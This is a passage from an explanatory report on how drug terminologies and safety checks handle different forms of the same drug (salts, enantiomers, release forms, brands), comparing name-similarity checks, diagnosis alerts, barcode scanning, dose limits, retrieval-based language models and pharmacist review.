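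The second block of citalopram's InChIKey also can't distinguish a racemate from a structure whose stereochemistry someone forgot to draw. Any structure without stereochemical or isotopic detail gets `UHFFFAOYSA`, so escitalopram drawn without its stereochemistry would get citalopram's key.

### Salts far apart, enantiomers at zero

A distance measure used to build chemistry datasets has the same limitation. To test a model on unfamiliar molecules, researchers try to exclude from the test set any molecules that closely resemble those in the training set. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, examined a widely used rule for doing this on a library of 227,690 structures.

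The rule compares two molecules by pairing up as many of their bonds as possible. Each single bond has a weight of 1, each aromatic bond 1.5 and each double bond 2, and hydrogen atoms don't count. If W is the total bond weight of a structure, then:

**distance = W(A) + W(B) − 2 × W(largest shared part)**

Two molecules count as near if the distance between them is below 10. A counter-ion that appears in only one of the two records adds its full bond weight to the distance. Chloride adds 0, maleate 10, tartrate 11 and citrate 14, so a free base and its tartrate count as far apart. Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds, so the distance between them is 0.

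Applying the formula to drugs discussed earlier gives some odd results:

| Pair | Distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citalopram and escitalopram | 0 | Near |
| Carbamazepine and its dihydrate | 0 | Near |
| Metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate | 2 | Near |
| Escitalopram and escitalopram oxalate | 7 | Near |
| Metoprolol and metoprolol tartrate | 33 | Far |

The last distance is so large because the salt contains two metoprolol units. The tartrate contributes 11 and the second metoprolol 22.

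These distances apply to raw records. Oga and colleagues remove counter-ions and stereochemistry before they measure anything, because otherwise a drug could be in the training set as a free base and in the test set as a salt, and the model would be tested on a drug it was trained on. Merging the forms is right for that purpose, but a dataset cleaned this way can't be used to teach a model the difference between escitalopram and citalopram, or to test whether it can distinguish them.

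### The case for coarse entries

Coarse entries let researchers combine reports that name the same drug in different ways. The FDA's database of suspected side effects doesn't standardise drug names. Parry and colleagues built a tool, Aioli, that maps the names to RxNorm and then moves most matches up to the ingredient level. It matched 94.1 percent of 59.7 million drug records.

Pooling matters most for rare reactions. Suppose six reports link a reaction to metoprolol, two under "metoprolol", two under "metoprolol succinate" and two under "Toprol-XL". One common screening rule excludes any drug-reaction pair with fewer than three reports, so all six would go unnoticed if the three names were separate entries.

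Coarse entries are also easier to get right. Two experts checked 115 of Aioli's RxNorm matches and accepted 106, or 92.2 percent. In five of the nine errors, the ingredient was correct but the entry added dosage information that the report didn't contain. If only the ingredient counted, accuracy would be 96.5 percent. The sample is small, but accuracy rises because a coarse entry contains fewer details that can be wrong.

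The other four errors still counted as errors under coarser scoring. In one, the tool chose "isosorbide" for isosorbide mononitrate. Isosorbide alone is a diuretic, while isosorbide mononitrate treats angina, so deleting a word from a drug's name doesn't always give a more general term for the same drug.

A coarse level is also a useful fallback when the exact product has no match. Katsch and colleagues matched 18,390 of Austria's 19,273 drug entries (95.42 percent), and 73.65 percent matched something more specific than an ingredient. The other 26.35 percent matched only an ingredient (about 22 percent if the 73.65 percent is a share of all entries rather than of matched entries). A study that accepted only exact products would miss these medicines. If it also accepted ingredients, it could count the patients who took metoprolol, though it couldn't tell which of them took the extended-release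 tablet.

Pooling can also hide a problem with one form. Suppose fainting is mentioned in 4 percent of 1,000 reports about immediate-release metoprolol and 1 percent of 9,000 reports about the extended-release tablet. If 1 percent of reports about other drugs mention fainting, the immediate-release tablet has four times the usual share. Pooling the two forms lowers the share to 1.3 percent, which few screening methods would flag. Researchers therefore need to be able to separate the two forms again after a first pooled search.

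Allergy and interaction checks usually need coarse entries as well. RxNorm's ingredient level groups the two metoprolol salts under one number but gives citalopram and escitalopram (Lexapro) different numbers. Lexapro's label contraindicates it for people allergic to citalopram, but a check that looks only for matching numbers would let the prescription through. The check also needs a link between escitalopram, the enantiomer, and citalopram, the racemate.

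### The case for fine entries

A terminology needs finer entries for dosing than for allergy checks, because citalopram and escitalopram have different doses, and bupropion SR and XL have different schedules. Salts matter when the number on the package could refer to either the salt or the parent drug. The library's example of an RxNorm entry, naproxen 250 mg tablets, includes the source name "NAPROXEN SODIUM 250 mg". Including that name is safe if the 250 mg refers to naproxen. If it referred to the sodium salt, the tablet would contain only 228 mg of naproxen.

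Measures of the quality of care can also depend on the form. Optum's *Metoprolol succinate*, a list of RxNorm codes, identifies patients with heart failure whose metoprolol follows treatment guidelines. It excludes codes that aren't specific to the succinate. A hospital that stored only "metoprolol" couldn't use the list, and if every metoprolol patient were counted instead, the hospital would get credit for prescribing the tartrate.

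#### The UK's warning flag

Even a precise generic entry may be too coarse for substitution. The UK's dm+d has four levels. A *virtual medicinal product* is the generic description, such as "Tacrolimus 1mg modified-release capsules", and an *actual medicinal product* adds the supplier, as in "Advagraf 1mg modified-release capsules (Astellas Pharma Ltd)". The other two levels add the pack size to each of these.

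For oral tacrolimus, a drug terminology should keep the level that names the supplier, because British doctors should prescribe the drug by brand. PSNC's *Brand name prescribing status for Tacrolimus products updated on dm+d* reports that the NHS Business Services Authority, which runs dm+d, added the warning "Caution – AMP level prescribing advised" to the generic entries for four strengths of modified-release capsule. AMP stands for actual medicinal product. PSNC, which represented community pharmacies, had asked for the change.

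The flag is a good compromise because researchers can still use the generic entry to count tacrolimus patients, while prescribing software can respond to the flag by asking for a brand. A language model connected to the dictionary could also ask for a brand if it receives the flag along with the name.

A missing flag doesn't prove that brands are interchangeable, though. The dictionary's policy is not to flag a generic entry with an approved name if only one licensed product has ever been available. Such an entry is unambiguous only until a second product becomes available. PSNC also pointed out that primidone 50 mg tablets had no flag, although it thought they should.

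Determining a drug's legal status sometimes requires the finest level of identity, that of the product. A UNII or a full InChIKey is enough to distinguish levomethorphan from dextromethorphan, but not to identify the levmetamfetamine inhalers that US law exempts from controlled-substance regulation.

### Choosing the level by task

A workable rule is to use the coarsest level at which every form under an entry has the same right answer. If L(x) is the entry for form x and f(x) is the right answer for that form, a level is safe for a task when:

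**L(x) = L(y) implies f(x) = f(y)**

A level that breaks this condition produces false merges. Choosing the coarsest of the safe levels keeps false splits to a minimum. The rule gives a different level for each of these four tasks:

| Task | Too coarse | Right level | Too fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check a prescription for a patient allergic to citalopram | Drug class, which blocks every similar antidepressant | Active moiety, with enantiomers and racemate together | RxNorm ingredient, which misses escitalopram |
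| Count US heart failure patients on the recommended metoprolol | Ingredient, which includes the tartrate | Precise ingredient, metoprolol succinate | Branded drug, which misses generic copies |
| Dispense tacrolimus in the UK | Generic product, which merges brands | Brand, strength and dose form | Pack, which treats two pack sizes as different medicines |
| Decide whether a US shop can sell a levmetamfetamine inhaler without a prescription | Substance, which is in Schedule II | The exact exempted product | Individual package, which adds nothing |

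The second row works only in countries where the succinate is always the extended-release form, so the rule has to be applied to the products actually on sale. One code in Optum's list, "Toprol Oral Product", depends on a similar assumption. It names no salt, so it is safe only as long as everything sold as Toprol contains the succinate.

Some questions need more detail than any level of the terminology provides. If a patient is allergic to a dye in one manufacturer's tablet, even the branded entry may not list the dye, and someone has to read the package.

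### Store the finest level and merge upward

Most medical records serve several of these tasks, and no single level suits them all, so a record should store the most specific level that the source supports, which can then be grouped into broader levels as each task requires. A program that has the code for Toprol-XL 50 mg can follow RxNorm's links to metoprolol succinate for the heart failure count and to metoprolol for an interaction check. A program that has only the code for metoprolol can't recover the specific product, because that code links to both salts and many tablets and doesn't show which one was meant.

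A system should record a drug at the finest level that the source supports, even if the terminology offers a finer one. If a note lists only "metoprolol 50 mg", the system should store the ingredient and the strength, and mark the salt and the release form as not stated. Choosing the most likely tablet would repeat Aioli's most common error, adding details that the report didn't contain. Storing the UNII for metoprolol would also be wrong, because that code identifies the free base and the patient's tablet almost certainly contains a salt.

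The system should also keep the original text and the terminology version. The National Library of Medicine sometimes merges or splits RxNorm codes, though it never reuses a retired code and publishes files that trace the changes. Links between levels can also be wrong. Katsch and colleagues found duplicate entries and erroneous relationships in the vocabularies they were mapping to. If a link maps a tablet to the wrong ingredient, every task that uses that link to group drugs by ingredient will repeat the error, and only the original text will show what the doctor wrote.

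## Why checks on names miss these errors, and what catches them

Most checks on drug names are designed to catch misspellings and mix-ups between unrelated drugs, so they usually miss a wrong form of the right drug. If somebody orders metoprolol tartrate instead of the succinate, the spelling is correct, the drug suits the illness and the name appears in every catalogue. Checks on the product itself, such as a barcode scan or a dose limit, catch more of these errors, but each works only at certain steps between the doctor's order and the patient.

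### Spelling distance and word overlap

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of characters a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Adding "e" and "s" to the front of "citalopram" gives "escitalopram", so the distance is 2. A spelling checker typically treats two names within a set distance of each other as one name with a typing error.

Word overlap, or *Jaccard similarity*, works on whole words:

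**overlap = number of shared words / number of distinct words in both names**

The names "metoprolol succinate" and "metoprolol tartrate" have three distinct words between them and share one, so their overlap is 1/3. Korpela and colleagues report that RxNorm's approximate matching, which the RxMap tool relies on, uses this kind of score.

| Names | Edit distance | Word overlap | Same meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
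| copper sulfate, copper sulphate | 2 | 0.33 | Yes |
| albuterol, salbutamol | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| citalopram, escitalopram | 2 | 0 | No |
| bupropion SR, bupropion XL | 2 | 0.33 | No |
| metoprolol succinate, metoprolol tartrate | 6 | 0.33 | No |
| amphotericin B, amphotericin B liposomal | 10 | 0.67 | No |

An edit-distance cut-off of 2 accepts the British spelling "sulphate", but it also accepts escitalopram for citalopram. A cut-off of 1 rejects both. Word overlap has the same problem, because any cut-off that accepts "sulphate" also accepts the wrong salt of metoprolol. Combining the two measures doesn't help, because the copper sulfate pair and the bupropion pair score the same on both, so no combination of cut-offs can accept the first and reject the second.

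A table of synonyms would fix the sulphate and salbutamol cases, but the check would then depend on the table, and somebody who knows the drugs would have to decide what goes in it.

Strict cut-offs also miss many real misspellings. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* compared cut-offs of one to four characters on medical records in Portuguese. For propranolol, the F1 score was 0.31 with a cut-off of 1, 0.82 with a cut-off of 2 and 0.96 with a cut-off of 4. A cut-off of 1 was also the worst for furosemide, prednisone and metoclopramide. To find its misspellings, a hospital therefore needs a cut-off loose enough to accept escitalopram as a misspelling of citalopram.

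FDA's more elaborate software, Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA), scores how alike two names look and sound from 0 to 100. FDA counts 70 or more as high similarity, a threshold it derived from brand names. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names from two official lists of confusable drugs. The scores ranged from 46, for metformin and metronidazole, to 90, and only 48 percent of the pairs reached 70.

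Yet each name also had an average of 11 high-similarity matches among other marketed drugs. For 72 percent of the names, at least one other drug scored higher than the listed partner. A cut-off of 70 would therefore miss about half of the listed pairs and flag many others. Most of the listed pairs are unrelated drugs, the kind of mix-up that name comparison should catch best.

### Capital letters and lists of confusable names

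Mixed-case or "tall man" lettering capitalises the letters that differ between two similar names, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE. ISMP (2023) lists recommended spellings and describes the usual rule, which is to work from the left, capitalise everything from the point where the names diverge, and then return any shared letters at the end to lowercase.

The rule would turn the pairs above into "citalopram" and "EScitalopram", and "SUCCINate" and "TARTRate". The list contains neither pair, but it does include a few pairs of related forms, such as oxyCODONE and OxyCONTIN, an extended-release brand of the same drug, or DEPO-Medrol and SOLU-Medrol, two injectable forms of the same steroid.

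Adding the missing pairs would help only when the qualifier is written down. An order for plain "metoprolol" has no "succinate" to capitalise. Software that converts all text to capitals, as RxMap does, also erases the distinction before the text is read.

It isn't clear that Tall Man (mixed-case) lettering reduces errors even for unrelated drugs. In an eye-tracking experiment described in *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels*, people looked at the wrong packs for 1.42 seconds when the names were in mixed case and 1.90 seconds when they were in lowercase. But AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* summarises a study that followed 12 look-alike errors in 42 US children's hospitals over nine years and found no reduction after the hospitals adopted the lettering. The errors were already rare, so the study could have missed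 a small benefit. ISMP calls the evidence mixed and still recommends the lettering as one measure among several.

The longer list of confused names from ISMP (2024) covers more forms. It pairs citalopram with escitalopram, saquinavir free base with saquinavir mesylate, anhydrous betaine with its hydrochloride, and Wellbutrin SR with Wellbutrin XL. It doesn't pair ketamine with esketamine, cetirizine with levocetirizine, or colistin with colistimethate. It pairs tacrolimus with tamsulosin, an unrelated drug, but doesn't pair Prograf with any once-daily tacrolimus product. Because the bupropion entries use brand names, a program that searches the list for "bupropion XL" finds nothing.

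Gaps like these are hard to avoid because ISMP builds the list from reported errors, as ECRI's *Updated ISMP List of Often Confused Drug Names Now Available* explains. According to MDedge, ISMP added more than 80 pairs after its 2019 version, including citalopram and escitalopram. By then, escitalopram had been on the US market for well over a decade.

Even a complete list of easily confused names would not show which one the doctor meant. An alert on "metoprolol tartrate" appears for every correct order as well as for the wrong ones.

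Dutch pharmacies have tried such alerts, and Campmans, van Rhijn and colleagues surveyed the users in *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* (2018). The software's designers limited the alerts to eight pairs of names so that staff wouldn't start ignoring them. One pair was haloperidol injection and its long-acting depot form, haloperidol decanoate. Of 230 respondents who had noticed the name alerts, 20 said one had prevented a wrong drug from leaving their pharmacy. Nine respondents asked for an alert to be added for immediate-release and sustained-release oxycodone.

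Those figures come from memory, and only some pharmacies replied, so they show that such alerts sometimes work but not how often. Respondents also said that the doctor has usually made the error before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and they wanted the same alerts in doctors' software.

### Checking that the name exists

Looking up a name in an approved list does catch invented drugs. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests language models on fake names made from an invented stem and a real drug ending, such as "dimicillin", modelled on ampicillin. The ending can be enough for a model to treat the name as a real drug, but a lookup in RxNorm would reject it. Checking a list of full product names would also catch the non-existent "Lopressor XL".

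*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dictionary check marks every listed name as correct and every unlisted name as misspelled, so a new drug sets off a false alarm. Both salts of metoprolol are on any such list, as are citalopram and escitalopram, so the check misses a swap within either pair.

Lu and colleagues trained small language models to do better. Their best model had an F1 of 0.859 on RxNorm names it hadn't seen in training, and the best score on unfamiliar names from nursing-home records was 0.696. Such models would help with misspelled entries like "morphin sulfate", which appeared in those records. But even a perfect score on this task would not show whether a patient should be taking escitalopram or citalopram.

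### Alerts for a missing diagnosis

A different kind of check compares the drug with the patient's illness. At a university hospital in Chicago, an alert appeared when a doctor ordered certain drugs for a patient whose record contained no matching diagnosis, for example when a doctor ordered metformin for a patient with no diabetes on file. The doctor could add a diagnosis, dismiss the alert or cancel the order. The hospital had introduced the alerts to improve its diagnosis records, but the alerts also led some doctors to notice that they had picked the wrong drug.

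Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, went through 127,458 of these alerts from April 2006 to February 2012. They counted an intercepted error only if it met several conditions:

- The doctor abandoned the first order.
- The same doctor ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes.
- Two clinicians who read the chart separately found no plausible reason for the first drug.

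Of the 2,410 abandoned orders, 731 passed the computerised part of this test. Chart review left 176 errors, or one for every 724 alerts. Only 3 of the 39 pairs of names involved were on the most widely used list of confusable names, which is another sign of how incomplete such lists are.

The most common pair was two forms of one drug. In 100 of the 176 errors, the doctor started to order fluticasone and then switched to nasal fluticasone. The alert worked because inhaled fluticasone treats asthma and the nasal spray treats nasal allergies, so a patient with only a nasal allergy had no diagnosis that matched the first order. Another error involved minoxidil, which treats high blood pressure as a tablet and baldness when applied to the scalp.

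Most of the forms of a drug described in the earlier sections treat the same illness, so this check would not catch a mix-up between them. A diagnosis of depression matches both citalopram and escitalopram, and a diagnosis of fungal infection matches every kind of amphotericin. The Chicago system also set its alerts for beta blockers as a group. The man who died after 300 mg of metoprolol tartrate had heart failure, so such an alert probably would not have fired.

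A stricter version could check orders against each product's approved uses. In the United States, only the succinate is approved for heart failure, so an order for the tartrate in a patient with heart failure and no other heart condition would set off the alert. But many such patients also have high blood pressure, which would match either salt.

Nobody knows how many wrong orders doctors completed despite the alerts, so the 0.14 percent isn't an error rate. Galanter and colleagues suspect that doctors ignored many alerts. The count also depends on how similar two names had to be, a threshold the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily.

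### A record with a field for each difference

Software can check a drug's form more reliably if the order has separate fields for the active moiety, the salt or hydrate, the stereochemistry, the dosage form, the release, the strength and the basis of strength. A blank field then shows that something is missing, which the text "metoprolol 50 mg" doesn't. Each field also needs to allow "not stated" and "not applicable", because an intravenous injection has no release form, while an incomplete order for a tablet may leave it out.

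Suppose an American hospital receives the order "colistimethate 720 mg IV daily" for an adult with normal kidneys. The doctor copied the dose from an article that measures the prodrug, so the intended dose is 300 mg of colistin base activity. In an illustrative system, the record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Active moiety | colistin |
| Salt or hydrate | colistimethate sodium (a prodrug) |
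| Stereochemistry | only one form on sale |
| Dosage form | powder for injection |
| Release | not applicable |
| Strength of the product | 150 mg per vial |
| Basis of strength | colistin base activity |
| Dose ordered | 720 mg a day |
| Basis of the dose | **not stated** |

The basis appears twice because the vial and the order can use different ones, and in the fatal case of 2011 they did. The system then handles the order in four steps:

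1. A language model reads the order and fills in only what it states. The details of the vial come from the hospital's product file.
2. The blank field triggers a question to the doctor: does 720 mg mean colistimethate sodium or colistin base activity?
3. The doctor answers that it means colistimethate sodium. Ordinary code, not the language model, divides 720 by 2.4 and gets 300 mg of base activity, or two vials.
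4. The product code of the vial retrieves the limit for that product, 300 mg of base activity a day for this patient, and the order passes.

If the doctor had answered "base activity", the dose would have been 2.4 times the limit, and the software would have stopped the order. The factor of 2.4 has to come from a maintained table, because calculating it from molar masses gives the wrong number.

The dose limit would have stopped this order even without the question, but it wouldn't stop a smaller one. Suppose a patient with poor kidney function should get 100 mg of base activity a day, and the doctor writes 240 mg, again meaning the prodrug. If the pharmacy reads that as base activity, the patient gets 2.4 times the intended dose, which is still under a general adult limit of 300 mg.

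People don't reliably ask these questions themselves. *Nature of dispensing errors in selected hospitals providing free healthcare*, a study from Sri Lanka, describes a prescription for "1 tab" of hydrochlorothiazide with no strength. The doctor meant 50 mg, but the pharmacist didn't query the prescription and dispensed the 25 mg tablets the pharmacy had.

However, the system should ask about a blank only when the possible entries would lead to different actions. The same rule applies to how specific a terminology entry must be for a task. A missing salt name makes no difference for trazodone, but for metoprolol it usually matters in a dosing order, though not in an allergy check.

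A laboratory can use a shorter version of the record. "0.0250 mol copper sulfate" leaves the hydrate field blank, but the system may not have to ask anyone which hydrate it is. Scanning the bottle gives the registry number, which identifies the hydrate, and code then calculates the mass.

### Which errors each check can catch

The table compares the checks on three errors. In the first, a doctor who wants 300 mg of metoprolol succinate orders the tartrate. In the second, the doctor correctly orders liposomal amphotericin, but the pharmacy supplies Fungizone. In the third, the doctor orders 20 mg of citalopram, and the pharmacy supplies 20 mg of escitalopram. The entries are based on how each check works, not on a trial.

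| Check | Tartrate ordered by mistake | Fungizone supplied by mistake | Escitalopram supplied by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name is on an approved list | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Alert for a missing diagnosis | Probably misses | Misses | Misses |
| Barcode compared with the order | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Dose limit | Catches, if there is a limit for each single dose | Catches, if the software reads the vial's code | Misses in most adults |

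#### Barcode scanning

American drug packages carry a National Drug Code, which *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* describes as a ten-digit number whose first of three segments identifies the manufacturer. Products that differ in salt, release form or brand have different codes. Scanning the code therefore distinguishes nearly all forms of a drug, as long as the order also specifies the form. If the order says only "metoprolol 50 mg", software may accept either the tartrate or the succinate tablet.

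Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a Dutch hospital before and after it introduced barcode scanning at the bedside (*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*). The system warned of a wrong medicine, a wrong strength per unit or a wrong dosage form, but it didn't check the number of tablets. The share of doses with any error fell from 19.5 to 15.8 percent, and the share with a potentially harmful error from 3.0 to 0.3 percent.

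Errors in the dosage form affected 0.3 percent of the doses that nurses scanned and 2.4 percent of those they didn't. That difference fits the scanner's purpose, but nurses scanned only 55.9 percent of medicines and may have skipped those that were already harder to handle. The hospital also introduced automated single-dose packaging at the same time, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to scanning alone.

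The effect on picking errors in the pharmacy looks larger. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a Japanese hospital that introduced dispensing robots, with barcode scanning for medicines that the main robot couldn't store. Before the change, pharmacists caught 16 picks of the wrong dosage form and 83 of the wrong strength in 158,548 orders. In the last three months of the study, they caught no errors of either kind in 114,111 orders. Takase and colleagues give a diclofenac suppository picked in place of a tablet as an example of a wrong dosage form, but they don't count errors in salt or release form separately.

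Scanning fails when people work around it. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, some described staff who scanned after giving the drug, or who scanned one bottle and then also used a second that held a different product. Others had found the wrong drug inside a correctly coded bottle. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* notes that such systems also sometimes give a warning when the drug and quantity are correct.

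None of this would have helped the man with heart failure, because his order was for metoprolol tartrate and the barcode on the tartrate tablets would have matched it. The prescription for Ray McMahon, the pathologist who died in Manchester, was correct but the vial was wrong, so scanning the vial against a sufficiently specific order could have stopped the infusion.

#### Dose limits for each product

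A dose limit can catch a wrong order if the software checks the dose against it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Amphotericin Mixups Continue* (2013) describes a child in California whose doctor meant to order liposomal amphotericin but chose the conventional product, at more than three times the conventional product's limit. The ordering screen displayed a reminder to check the dose against the limit, but the doctor could continue without doing so. The reviewing pharmacist saw that a consultant had approved the liposomal brand but didn't notice the mismatch, and the nurse didn't catch the error either. The child died three hours after receiving the drug.

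In this case, a structured record could have had every field filled in and still contained the error, because the order clearly specified the wrong formulation. Patient Safety Solutions argues that ordering software, which usually has the patient's weight, should calculate the dose and block the order until the doctor has called a pharmacist. The hospital instead removed the conventional product from the ordering screen. Either measure might lead a doctor to choose the liposomal product when the conventional one is right.

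Maximum dose limits catch a mix-up between two forms only when the dose of one is too high for the other. They don't catch underdoses, such as the liposomal product given at the conventional product's dose. They allow 20 mg of escitalopram for most adults because that is the labelled maximum. A limit on the daily total would allow 300 mg of metoprolol tartrate, which is acceptable over a day but not all at once, so the software also needs a limit on single doses.

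#### Retrieval from drug references

Giving a language model the right reference text should reduce errors of memory. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 141 practice questions for the US pharmacist licensing exam. One model reduced each question to three to six key terms, a search service returned up to 200 words about the drug, and a second model answered with that text in its prompt.

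Retrieval raised the scores of all five models tested by 7 to 21 percentage points, but the gain was statistically significant only for the three smaller ones. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, it corrected 28 answers and made 15 right ones wrong. GPT-5 scored 92 percent without retrieval, higher than any of the five models scored with it.

DrugRAG doesn't score questions about forms separately, so it doesn't show whether retrieval helps with them. Its design could also lose the form, because a summary of three to six terms may leave out "succinate", and the structured text has fields for the drug's name and dosage limits but apparently none for the salt or release form. Without retrieval, several models repeatedly confused Tavist (clemastine) with Tavist ND (loratadine), which have entirely different active ingredients.

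The FormBench retrieval tests of 2026 point to the same weakness, since a general-purpose search rarely found the right passage among similar ones. A system that already has the product code can avoid this by fetching the label for that code instead of choosing between nearly identical passages. The model then only has to read the label correctly.

#### Review by a pharmacist

Of these checks, only a pharmacist can phone the doctor to find out what they meant. The Japanese figures give a rough measure of how well a second look works. Before the pharmacy introduced the robots, pharmacists verifying each other's work caught 324 dispensing errors, and patients or other staff found 24 more after the medicines had left the pharmacy. The pharmacists therefore caught 93 percent of the known errors, including 16 of the 18 that involved the wrong dosage form. The true share is lower if some errors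 went unnoticed.

In the Sri Lankan study, the dosage-form errors were mainly modified tablets dispensed in place of ordinary ones that the patient was supposed to break or crush. In these cases the prescription was correct and the wrong product was picked, which is easier to spot than a prescription for the wrong form. A reviewer who doesn't know that the other form exists can't catch the mix-up.

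Pharmacists interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* liked scanning partly because it saved time by replacing a second check by a colleague. Scanning seems a good substitute for catching picking errors, but only a colleague can question the order itself, so a hospital that replaces the second check with scanning should keep some human review of orders.

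### What the checks cost

Most orders are correct, so even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Galanter and colleagues put wrong-drug errors at one or more per thousand prescriptions. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for wrong forms, but suppose it is also one per thousand, and that a check flags 90 percent of the wrong orders and 5 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 orders, it would flag about 50 correct ones and 0.9 wrong ones, so about one alert in 57 would be justified. If it flagged only 0.5 percent of correct orders, about one alert in seven would be justified.

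The system needs to leave out unimportant questions, because people who see dozens of useless warnings a day learn to dismiss them all, including the important ones. This is called *alert fatigue*. The Dutch pharmacists wanted alerts only for confusions that were frequent or had serious consequences. A sensible system would block an order when the wrong form could kill, as with amphotericin, display a question when the dose or schedule depends on the form, and otherwise show nothing.

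Some questions can't be answered right away. If an old record says "metoprolol 50 mg" and the patient is unconscious, the doctor on duty can't know which tablet it was. Software that doesn't let staff save an incomplete record will push them to guess, and later readers won't be able to tell the guess from a fact. Allowing "not stated" shows that the detail is missing until somebody can call the patient's pharmacy or look at the bottle.

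The hardest errors to catch are wrong values entered in the right field. A doctor who picks "tartrate" from a menu by mistake produces a complete record, so no gap prompts a question. Other fields may reveal the mistake, such as a once-daily schedule for an immediate-release tablet. But if the doctor also changes the schedule to suit the tartrate, the fields agree, and only a comparison with the patient's own tablets or the original note would show that the form is wrong.
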